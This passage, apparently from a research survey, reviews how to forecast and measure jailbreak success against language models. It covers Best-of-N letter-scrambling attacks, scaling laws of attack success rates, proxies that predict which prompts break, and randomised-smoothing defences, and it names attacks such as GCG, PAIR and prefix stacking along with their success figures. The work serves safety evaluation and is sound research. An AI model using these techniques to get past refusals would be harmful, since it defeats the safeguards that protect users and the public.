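In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured such curves on commercial models. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and randomly changed the letters and capitalisation while keeping the text readable. For each request, they tried up to 10,000 variants and stopped at the first harmful answer. A model graded the answers, and people checked every one it flagged.

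The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sending each request once, unchanged, succeeded on 0.6% of requests to Claude and none to Gemini. On the Claude and GPT models, more than half of the successes came within the first 100 variants.

Many of the successful variants were lucky. When the team sent each one another 100 times at temperature 1, it produced a harmful answer only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. The team also found no pattern separating successful variants from unsuccessful ones. The changes still mattered, because on the three models compared, trying 500 variants broke 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as sampling 500 answers to the unaltered text. Best-of-N seems to work by accumulating small chances. That makes its results easier to forecast than those of a search, since each attempt is a fresh draw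 with the same probability of success.

Hughes and colleagues found that the ASR after N attempts, or ASR@N, roughly follows a power law, −log(ASR@N) = aN⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants fitted for each model. Once most requests have been broken, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of requests still unbroken. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts cut that share in half. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the text ASR at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with a high ASR.

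### Why the hardest requests set the curve

The power law is surprising because a request that breaks with probability p on each attempt survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain it by the spread of success rates across requests. The weak requests break early and leave the harder ones, so the average survival rate falls much more slowly than it would for a single request. They prove that the unbroken share falls as N⁻ᵇ if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of success rates near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹.

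They also explain an exception in the Best-of-N data. The unbroken share for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law, and every request to that model broke within the permitted attempts. No group of requests had rates close to zero, which would have slowed the decline.

An average noise error rate is therefore a poor basis for a forecast. The requests that are easiest to break contribute most to the average, while the result of many attempts depends on those that are hardest to break. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out that knowing whether a request's success rate is 25% or 75% hardly helps, since it will break almost at once either way. Their method makes each new attempt on a request with the fewest successes so far.

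Kazdan and colleagues also criticise the usual forecasting method, which fits a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes. All the points on the curve come from the same samples, so their errors are not independent. The early part of the curve may also slope differently from the rest. With little data, some fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

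Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER. It assumes that the success rates of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The smaller α is, the more requests have rates close to zero. The forecast takes three steps:

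1. Make n attempts on every request and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most probable, allowing for the fact that n attempts measure each request's rate only roughly.
3. Calculate ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 70% of requests break within 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.3. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken 30% by 0.1^0.3, or about one half. That leaves about 15% unbroken, so the forecast is that about 85% of requests break within 1,000 attempts.

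Step 3 holds because, under the Beta distribution, the unbroken share approaches a constant times N^(−α) as N grows. The constant is Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Feng and colleagues avoid calculating this constant by starting from the measured ASR@n. The widely spread model in the table above has α = 0.2, so each tenfold increase in attempts breaks about a third of the remaining requests, and the unbroken share falls from 69% to 45% to 29%.

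SABER was compared with a simpler baseline that assumes each request's true success rate equals its observed rate. If 100 attempts at a request all fail, the baseline estimates a rate of zero and predicts that no later attempt will succeed. But with a true rate of 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts all fail and a 99% chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds.

The tests combined three attacks, two models and two judges, using the same 159 requests as Hughes and colleagues. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict ASR@1000, with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. Its largest error was 6 points. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, which is less safe for a developer than forecasting too high.

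The method cuts the number of attempts for a full set of requests from 159,000 to 15,900. That is still many more than a quick noise test with 20 copies of each prompt needs. Feng and colleagues found that using 80 requests instead of 159 raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points.

The difference between the two judges' results was larger than the error in the forecast. After 1,000 random text changes to each request, Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 97.6% according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other.

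Which of two attacks works better can also depend on the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse on a single attempt than ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 they led by 92.6% to 75.2%. The ranking of two models can reverse in the same way if their success rates have different spreads, so a ranking by single-attempt error rates may not hold against an attacker who makes many attempts.

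### A power law, an exponential or neither

Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve at large N, and so about how far anyone can extend it. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report that the unbroken share fell as a power law when they sampled repeated answers to plain harmful requests. The share could fall exponentially when they first added text found by an automated search, either GCG or AutoDAN.

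They attribute the difference to the safest requests. Without the added text, some requests have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, but with it, even the safest request may have a minimum rate above zero. If that minimum is 1% per attempt, the share of requests still unbroken after 1,000 attempts can't be higher than 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The added text had this effect on Llama-3.2-3B, but GPT-Turbo-4.5, a stronger model, still followed the power law under attack.

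*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the clean power law and the switch to an exponential. It borrows a model from physics in which an attempt must cross a barrier to produce a harmful answer. An attempt succeeds with probability e^−(B + h/T), capped at 1, where B is the request's basic resistance, h is an extra barrier that depends on the random variant, and T is the sampling temperature.

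The model has five parameters: the mean and spread of B across requests, two that describe how the typical size of h varies across requests, and the correlation between a request's B and its typical h. After each request's success rate is averaged over variants, the logarithms of these rates approximately follow a bell curve. Extremely low rates are then rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the exponent of the unbroken share's decline rises with the number of attempts instead of staying fixed. In Biroli's measurements, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. A fixed exponent would tend to make forecasts too low, as most of SABER's were.

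Biroli attributes the exponential decline to the limited number of requests in a benchmark. Eventually only the hardest request is left, and the chance that a single request survives always falls exponentially. When Biroli repeated the calculation on random subsets drawn from 400 requests, the switch to exponential decline came later in larger subsets, as expected if it depends on benchmark size.

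This is not conclusive, because Biroli tested random noise, mostly in the embeddings, rather than text found by a search. Such text makes the hardest request easier to break, so the exponential would appear earlier even under Biroli's explanation. Repeating the experiment by Halder and colleagues with benchmarks of several sizes could distinguish the two accounts. If the safest requests have a minimum success rate, the switch to the exponential should stop moving once the benchmark is large enough.

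Biroli's fitted values also give a real example of how the spread matters. By those values, the median request has a success rate of about 6% on Llama 3.1 8B and 5% on Qwen2.5-3B, so Llama looks slightly weaker. But the rates vary much more on Llama, where about 1.4% of requests have a rate below 0.1%, compared with practically none on Qwen. Llama would therefore have more unbroken requests after 1,000 attempts. (Biroli adjusted the noise strength separately for each model, so this is not a fair comparison of their safety.)

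Biroli tested the forecasts by fitting the five parameters to 100 variants of each request and predicting the result of 10,000. For two Qwen models, the predicted share of unbroken requests was typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the measured share. SABER's Beta distribution was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2.0. When 99% of requests have been broken, an error of a factor of two changes the ASR by only about one percentage point, so the difference matters mainly to a developer who wants to know whether any requests will remain unbroken.

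However, the fit used 30,000 answers per request (300 to each of the 100 variants), three times as many as the 10,000-attempt attack the forecast predicted. The test supports the shape of the curve but does not show that the method saves computation.

A method can accurately forecast how often a judge will flag answers as harmful, even when most of those flags are wrong. When people checked answers from Qwen2.5-3B, they found that only 14% of those flagged by Biroli's main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The five-parameter forecasts were about equally accurate with either judge.

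### The worst of many different queries

Best-of-N repeats the same request, but a deployed model receives many different ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of queries to try to predict how likely the most dangerous query in a much larger set is to produce a harmful output. The sample doesn't have to include a failure, because they measure each query's probability of producing that output.

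1. Measure this probability, p, for each query in a sample of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of their rarity. The top score has a rarity of 1 in 1,000, the second 2 in 1,000, and so on.
4. Extend the line to the rarity of interest, such as 1 in 100,000.

Suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing the output, and the line rises by 0.3 for each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries should then have a chance of about 2.3%. The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which the CLEVER score for image classifiers also uses, but with a different family of distributions.

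Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the predicted probability was within a factor of ten of the true one in 86% of cases. Over all the sample sizes they tried, that share fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the worst query's probability about a third of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to the whole sample instead of its ten highest scores, underestimated it 72% of the time.

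Most of these tests used the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but much lower than the probability of a harmful answer of any kind. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, but the team had to sample at least 100 answers per query.

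They also used the forecasts to choose between two models for generating attack queries, a cheap one and a better but more expensive one. The forecasts correctly identified the model that would find the more dangerous query in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A small sample can thus help rank sources of random queries, at least when the gap between them is large.

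### Rates too small to sample

Some failure rates are so low that even the probabilities of a few thousand queries reveal little about them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in transformers with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any chatbot. They fed the models random sequences of tokens and estimated how often a particular token would be the most probable next one. The true rates, measured with about 4.3 billion runs, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

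One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the target token, then weights each one to correct for how much more often the search finds it than random sampling would. One version adapts the search used by GCG. The other approach, activation extrapolation, works even if no sampled input produces the target token. It records the model's internal activations on random inputs, fits a distribution to them and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. Both approaches outperformed plain sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation.

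Estimating a rate and finding an attack are therefore closely related, but not the same. Wu and Hilton note that testers can turn any attack into an estimator if they can calculate the weights, but they can't always turn an estimator into an attack. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which looks random but is fixed by the input. Anyone can calculate how often a particular hash should occur, but finding an input that produces it is computationally infeasible.

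Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimates a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because its search finds no examples. They applied multilevel splitting, the rare-event method that Webb and colleagues had used on image networks, to the activations of the same small models. Splitting was usually more accurate than Wu and Hilton's best activation method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's method could score better because it tends to overestimate, an error that a safety tester might reasonably prefer.

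None of this work has yet tested jailbreaks. The inputs were random tokens and a single token counted as a failure, whereas a harmful answer has many tokens and needs a judge to assess it.

### Attackers who learn from refusals

All the forecasts of repeated attempts assume that a request's chance of succeeding stays the same, however many attempts have already failed. Attacks such as PAIR are designed to raise that chance by using each refusal to improve the next attempt. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such adaptive jailbreaks, Jones and colleagues study only adversaries who do not adapt, and Biroli states that GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR fall outside the barrier model.

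SABER's tests included two attackers that had learned from earlier attacks, Jailbreak-R1 (a model trained to rewrite requests) and ADV-LLM. Their training ended before the test began, so each attempt was still an independent draw. But Feng and colleagues needed 100 attempts from each attacker to forecast that attacker's results. On GPT-4.1-mini, under the same judge, ASR@1000 was 92.6% for random text changes, 75.2% for ADV-LLM and nearly 100% for Jailbreak-R1. A tester who had tried only the random changes could not have derived the other two figures.

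A forecast based on random changes to a prompt can be badly wrong if an attacker also adds fixed text. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a prefix built from earlier jailbreaks, which on its own succeeded on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding the prefix reduced the number of attempts Best-of-N needed to reach an ASR of 74% from about 6,000 per request to 274.

Attacks that use feedback may also have their own regular curves. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares sampling with optimisation, self-refinement and genetic algorithms, and fits each method's success against the attacker's computation with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. A tester would still have to run an attack to fit its curve. On Llama 3.1 8B, Best-of-N took up to 10,000 attempts per request to reach 94% success. PAIR passed that level with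 fewer than 30 attempts in tests by Vega and colleagues, although the two studies used different requests and judges.

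## Are the prompts and models that look fragile the ones that attacks break?

An evaluator who can't forecast how often an adaptive attacker will succeed might still predict which prompts or models that attacker will break first. Researchers have tried several measurements for this on language models that need little compute. Most use the model's activations or its answers to unaltered requests, and only a few are noise tests, but the others give a baseline that a noise test would have to outperform.

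### A stability score for prompts

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, rank prompts by a score that needs no noise and no answers from the model. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run each prompt in a collection through the model, and reduce its activations to one vector at the first layer and another at the last.
2. At each layer, link every prompt to its nearest neighbours, which produces two networks of prompts.
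3. For each pair of neighbours, divide their distance in the last-layer network by their distance in the first-layer network. Call this ratio γ.
4. Average γ³ + 1/γ³ over all of a prompt's neighbours.

If the model preserves every distance, γ is 1 and the score is 2. If it doubles or halves them all, the score is about 8.1. A high score therefore means the model moves similar prompts farther apart or different ones closer together.

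For ordinary sentences, the score tracks sensitivity to random edits. Cheng and colleagues randomly deleted, inserted and swapped text in film reviews, then measured how similar Llama 2 7B's representation of each edited sentence was to that of the original. The similarity was 0.987 for the most stable 1% of sentences and 0.916 for the least stable 1%. The gap was smaller on a second set of sentences, where the similarities were 0.993 and 0.984.

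They then ranked the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public collection, by stability and attacked them with GCG and AutoDAN. The attacks succeeded most often on the least stable tenth, and their success rate fell consistently towards the most stable tenth. AutoDAN, which was allowed up to 100 steps, also needed significantly fewer on unstable requests.

Testers would hope for this result, but it doesn't directly connect noise to attacks, because the random edits were to ordinary sentences and the attacks were on harmful requests. The main comparison also uses only about five requests per group, the least stable 1% and a random 1%.

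Another of their experiments raises doubts about what the score measures. They ranked the requests with one model's activations and attacked a different model. GCG succeeded against Llama 3 8B in 48% of cases on the requests that were least stable according to its own activations, and in 40% on those that were least stable according to GPT-2's. Against Llama 2 7B, the figures were 56% and 48%. (One attempt on each of five requests could only give a multiple of 20%, so these figures probably average several runs, and each gap may be as small as two attempts in 25.)

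Cheng and colleagues conclude that the ranking carries over well between models. But OpenAI never trained GPT-2 to refuse harmful requests, so its activations can't reveal a weak refusal. The score may instead pick out requests whose wording makes them easy to attack on any model.

### The harmful answers behind a refusal

Harmful reachability is more closely related to refusals. To estimate it, Kapoor and colleagues build a tree of possible answers, keeping at most the two most probable tokens at each step. After eight tokens, the tree has at most 256 branches. A judge labels each branch, and the estimate is the total probability of those labeled harmful. Paths outside the tree don't count as harmful.

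This estimate had rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73 with sampled success, and it can be used to choose jailbreak templates. When Kapoor and colleagues picked the template with the highest reachability for each request, the success rate was 2.6 to 7.4 times that of a randomly chosen template. Reachability still helped to predict success after they controlled for the overall strength of each request and template.

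However, both measurements describe the same prompt. One adds up the probabilities of harmful answers and the other samples from them, so they ought to agree. But a tester can skip running an attack only if the reachability of the plain request predicts what happens after an attacker rewrites it.

The table shows how poorly sensitivity to random perturbation predicts which models attacks break. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) resembles PAIR but develops several rewritten prompts at once and drops the weakest at each step.

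| Model | Reachability, plain request | Reachability, worst of 18 templates | TAP success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 33.3% | 20.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 65.8% | 53.8% |

Llama and the Qwen models looked almost identical before the attack, but the templates raised Llama's average reachability about 70-fold and the Qwen models' more than 200-fold.

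The template results also did not predict the results of the adaptive attacks. Llama had the lowest reachability both with and without templates, but PAIR broke it more often than it broke Qwen or Mistral, the other two models it attacked. The choice of attacker may explain part of this difference, since PAIR used Llama to attack Llama, but used Qwen to attack both Qwen and Mistral.

Llama's 0.144 also overstates its safety. When Kapoor and colleagues drew 100 answers for every combination of request and template, or 1,800 per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 77% of the requests.

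High reachability doesn't reliably identify the best attack prompt, either. In one experiment, TAP used reachability instead of a judge to decide which prompts to keep. Against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at least one of its prompts worked in 73.3% of runs, but the prompt it selected by reachability worked in only 31.7%. The tree covers only the first eight tokens, so a prompt with high reachability may make a harmful opening likely without leading to a complete harmful answer.

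### Some requests are weak against many attacks

A score that takes little compute can rank prompts by vulnerability only if that vulnerability is reasonably consistent across attacks. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of this consistency, at least within one family of attacks. They used GCG to find 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 combinations on each of four models.

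Many suffixes worked on some requests, while few worked on others. Similarity in meaning between a suffix's original request and the new request it was tried on explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Adding the identity of the requests and the suffix raised this to between 61% and 79%.

Ball and colleagues also found that requests were easier to break if their activations, before any attack, pointed less strongly in the refusal direction. This direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Once it is known, making this measurement for a request takes one run of the model and no added noise.

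It is less clear how much a model's weakness on a given request depends on the request and how much on the model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with models that other researchers had trained on 25 datasets, with three training runs per dataset. They then made two versions of each model, using the same safety training but with the examples in a different order. Every version answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

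After correction for sampling noise, the rates at which individual prompts got past refusals had a correlation of 0.984 between two copies of the same original training run, 0.811 between separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 between runs on different data. Much of a prompt's vulnerability is therefore common to all the models, so results from another model are a useful standard for judging proxies. A noise score that had a correlation of 0.7 with attack success across prompts might be less informative than those results.

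Chang and colleagues used prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 templates, which let them separate out the effects that runs share. The correlation between copies of the same run was 0.210 higher than the correlation between separate runs on the same data. The gap widened to 0.525 after they subtracted the average effect of each template and each request. Separate runs had agreed largely because strong templates work on most models and models usually refuse the plainest harmful requests.

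The remaining differences between models affect which attack works best. When two models were trained in separate runs on the same data, the same template was the most effective against both in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% for two copies of the same run.

The training data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model broke overall, the particular training run for 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples for 19%. Changing the order therefore noticeably affected how vulnerable a model was, but it hardly changed which prompts broke it.

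### Ranking models by their plain refusals

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of low-compute measurements across models, found that the simplest measurement ranked the models' robustness most accurately. The study attacked 33 open models with six methods, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. Each model received 727 attack prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and a request counted as broken if any of them worked.

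They tested three measurements that need less compute. The first sent the unaltered request and took a single greedily decoded answer. The second did the same but supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. The third searched for an attack directly in the embeddings.

Across model families, compliance with the unaltered requests had a rank correlation of 0.94 with success under the full set of attacks, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two measurements. It was also the best of the three at ranking versions of Llama 3 8B that had received different amounts of training against harmful answers. Sending the unaltered request took about one second, while the attacks took 29 minutes.

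The same measurement was a poor predictor of how often attacks would succeed. Most models complied with fewer than 5% of the plain requests; the exceptions were models that the attacks broke almost completely. Percentages this small can rank models without showing how much their attack success rates will differ.

Measuring how often a model fails on plain requests also takes many requests, because a small sample may contain no failures. Beyer and colleagues found that plain requests gave the best ranking only with 50 or more of them, and they expect the necessary number to rise as models improve. In the reachability study, none of the four models gave a harmful greedy answer to any of 100 plain requests, so even that sample was too small to rank them by this measure.

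None of these measurements is a noise test. Dubey and colleagues provide data for a more direct comparison, but for only six open-weight models. For each of 100 harmful requests, they drew 20 ordinary samples from each model and counted the request as broken if any sample was harmful. They also ran I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, and a soft-prompt attack, which uses gradients to find a suffix of embeddings that need not correspond to real text.

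| Model | Broken by 20 plain samples | Broken by I-GCG | Broken by soft prompts | Average noisy runs until first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 44% | 58% | 1.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 78% | 95% | 9.02 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 65% | 75% | 1.71 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 77% | 88% | 1.37 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 92% | 100% | 1.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 95% | 70% | 1.60 |

Dubey and colleagues report no correlations, so these are calculated from their published figures. Across the six models, failure under plain sampling has a rank correlation of about 0.83 with success under I-GCG and 0.26 with success under soft prompts. With so few models, a correlation of at least 0.83, positive or negative, would arise by chance about one time in 17.

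SmolLM3 and Mistral account for much of the higher correlation. These two models barely refuse, and plain sampling jailbroke them on slightly more requests than I-GCG did. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.4 for both attacks. Of the remaining four models, Llama is the hardest to break by every method, but the order of the other three depends on the method. Qwen is the most resistant of those three under plain sampling and the least resistant under both attacks.

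The lower figure is just as fragile, since leaving out Mistral alone raises it from 0.26 to 0.7. Soft prompts broke Mistral less often than plain sampling did. Dubey and colleagues also tested three attacks that alter the model's internals instead of its input. The rank correlations between plain sampling and these attacks are 0.89, 0.03 and −0.03.

The last column of the table shows how many copies of a request, each with random noise added to its embeddings, it took to get a harmful answer. This is closer to a noise test than plain sampling is. The noise outperformed the optimised attacks and eventually got a harmful answer to every request from every model.

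The success rate under noise therefore can't rank these models, so this comparison uses the number of runs each model needed and treats fewer runs as more fragile. The resulting rank correlation is about 0.37 with I-GCG and 0.03 with soft prompts. Qwen looks by far the most stable under noise because it needed about nine runs on average and the others needed fewer than two, yet soft prompts broke it on 95% of requests.

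This is weak evidence against noise tests, because the team chose the noise strength separately for each model to get the most harmful answers. A test at one fixed strength might rank the models differently. The other five models also needed such similar numbers of runs that their order means little. By contrast, Vega and colleagues' eight models ranked in almost the same order under random text noise as under DeepInception. These mixed results suggest that the choice of attack and models matters at least as much as the noise test itself.

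### The same attack under different instructions

Evaluators normally test a model in its default configuration, but companies that deploy one usually add a system prompt, which gives it standing instructions about its role or tone. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether instructions unrelated to safety affect jailbreaks. They prepared attacks on 50 harmful requests against models with no such instructions, then reused the same attacks after giving the models one of five personality descriptions. The models used greedy decoding, so sampling noise had almost no effect.

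On Llama 2 7B, the success rate of an attack that searches with token probabilities rose from 2% to 58% when the instructions described a conscientious personality. But on Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN's success rate fell from 54% without instructions to 2% with one of the personalities.

Across seven models and three attacks, at least one of the five personalities raised the success rate above the rate with no instructions in 18 of 21 cases. Chance alone would produce about 17 or 18 such cases if having no instructions were just like having any of the personalities, so the size of the changes is stronger evidence than the count.

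Everyday instructions had similar effects. The same search attack succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama 2 13B by default. Under 15 role descriptions that users had shared online, the success rate changed by anywhere from −10 to +50 percentage points. It rose most when the model was asked to act as a philosophy tutor.

No plain harmful request succeeded under any of the personalities. Plain compliance, which ranked models so well for Beyer and colleagues, would therefore not have distinguished a configuration where the attack succeeded 2% of the time from one where it succeeded 58% of the time. It is unknown whether a noise test would have distinguished them, but one run only in the default configuration could not have.

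The personalities changed the ranking of models much less than the success rates. For the attack that searches with token probabilities, the ranking of the seven models under each personality has a correlation of at least 0.92 with their default ranking, calculated from the published results. This is partly because the default success rates were so far apart, with two models below 15% and five at 88% or higher. Models with closer rates did separate or change places. An extravert personality reduced the success rate from 88% to 80% for Llama 3 8B, but from 90% to 38% for Llama 3.1 8B.

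Park and colleagues could predict many of these changes from the model's activations. On Llama 2 13B, they trained a simple classifier to separate successful attacks from failed ones using the activations just before the answer began. Across the default and the five personalities, the average position of the activations along the classifier's axis had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack's success rate. With the same axis, the correlation fell to 0.61 for the role descriptions from users. This method also can't replace an attack, because training the classifier requires an attack's results.

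### Weak refusals as a common cause

A model that only just refuses a request is likely to fail under noise, repeated sampling and attack. Refusal strength would then be a confounder, and noise sensitivity would correlate with jailbreak vulnerability even if it measured only how weakly the model refuses.

Researchers can check for this with a partial correlation, which estimates the relationship that remains between two measurements after removing what a third can explain. If r is the correlation between noise sensitivity and attack success, a the correlation between weak refusal and noise sensitivity, and b the correlation between weak refusal and attack success, the partial correlation is

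(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If r is 0.7, a is 0.8 and b is 0.85, the partial correlation is only 0.06. Noise sensitivity would look like a good predictor, but a tester who already knew how strongly the model refused each request would gain almost nothing from it.

The studies above make this a realistic possibility. Plain compliance ranked models well in the largest comparison, and activations related to refusal helped predict both which requests broke and which instructions weakened a model. None of the studies adjusts a noise score for refusal strength. Cheng and colleagues compared attacks on their least stable requests with attacks on random ones, but not with attacks on the requests the model refused least firmly.

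Why a noise score works matters when developers change how a model is trained, though it may not matter to a tester who only wants to know which prompts to attack first. For example, the adversarially trained model R2D2 resisted long random strings but not typos. If a noise score works only because it reflects refusal strength, such training can improve the score without making the model much harder to attack.

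Models also decide inconsistently on some requests because it is unclear whether they should refuse them. In an exploratory analysis, *The Instability of Safety* finds that decisions changed most often between samples in categories where it is unclear what counts as harmful. The paper sorts requests into categories by keyword, so the pattern is tentative.

Ambiguous requests are not always easy to attack. In tests by Dubey and colleagues, five other attacks failed on some requests that embedding noise broke, including requests for a personalised medical treatment plan and a bot that recommends investments. Noise succeeded on these two within 14 runs. One possible reason is that a model may answer such requests with general advice instead of refusing, so an attack designed to overcome refusals has little to overcome. Requests like these can be sensitive to noise but resistant to designed attacks.

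The judge can produce a false correlation as well. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026) drew 100 answers to each unaltered harmful request. A keyword search of the answers counted every request as broken, but a language model judge counted only half. A judge that wrongly flags harmless answers to certain requests will make those requests look both fragile under noise and vulnerable under attack.

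Chang and colleagues checked for a similar problem by labelling 1,200 answers by hand. Using the automatic judge's labels, the correlation between copies of the same training run was 0.203 higher than between separate runs. Using the human labels, it was 0.156 higher (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The difference was therefore real, but the automatic judge may have inflated it. A study that compares noise with attacks could reduce this risk by using a different judge for each, or by having people check a sample of both.

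## Can stability under noise be turned into a guarantee?

A ranking of prompts or models does not limit what an attacker can do. For image classifiers, noise can provide such a limit if the developer uses randomised smoothing, which changes the system so that it labels many noisy copies of each picture and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how large a change the smoothed classifier is certain to withstand.

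### From a noise test to a certified radius

Call the original classifier f and the smoothed one g. For a picture x, g returns the label that f gives most often to x plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Suppose f answers "cat" on at least a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then g answers "cat" for every picture closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, it is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

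To prove this, suppose an attacker shifts the picture by a distance r.

1. The shift moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The attacker succeeds if f mislabels at least half of the shifted cloud.
2. All that is known about f is that its errors make up at most 1 − p of the original cloud. The proof therefore looks for the worst classifier that meets this condition.
3. That classifier makes its errors at points that are common in the shifted cloud but rare in the original one. With Gaussian noise, the ratio between the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the shift, and it rises with that distance. The worst classifier therefore mislabels everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, which makes its error set a half-space.
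4. For the half-space to contain a share 1 − p of the original cloud, its boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the shift, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r from the centre of the cloud, so f labels a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of the copies correctly. This share stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

In the example, a shift of 0.3 could reduce the share of "cat" answers from 99% to 87% at worst, and a shift of 0.58 could reduce it to 50%.

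The radius is the same distance that the half-space formula gives for an error rate of 1 − p. For the original classifier, that distance was an estimate that assumed a flat boundary. For the smoothed classifier it is a guarantee, because for a given p, no boundary shape makes g less robust than a flat one. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone cannot justify a larger radius, since f might have a flat boundary.

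### The guarantee covers only the smoothed system

An attacker can still easily fool the original classifier, f, with a tiny change, because the spike-shaped error set described earlier begins 0.01 from the clean picture. But almost no noisy copies land in the spike, even if the attacker moves the picture into it, so g is unaffected.

Smoothing can also make a classifier easier to attack. In the example where the errors form a shell 5.71 from the picture and σ is 0.1, an attacker needs a change of 5.71 to fool the original classifier f, but only about 1.4 to fool the smoothed classifier g, because a change of that size pushes half of the noisy copies into the shell. The certified radius of 0.23 is still correct for g.

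A tester can only estimate p. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then 100,000 more to calculate a lower limit on p with 99.9% confidence. They certified a radius only if that limit was above one half. Even if all 100,000 copies get the guessed label, the certified radius is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. With 20 copies that all get that label, it would be 0.14 at the same σ.

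The classifier must also handle strong noise, which ordinary networks rarely see in training, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. Noise training alone did little against attacks in *PRBench*, but it helps more here because the system also takes a vote.

On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was correct and had a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of pictures. The noise at that setting typically has a length of 97, nearly 200 times that radius. Certifying a radius of 3 required σ = 1 and succeeded on only 12% of pictures, while accuracy without an attack fell from 67% to 44%.

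### Attack strings that break under noise

*SmoothLLM* adapts this idea to jailbreaks. The defence makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy and gets an answer to each. A judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and the system returns an answer from the majority.

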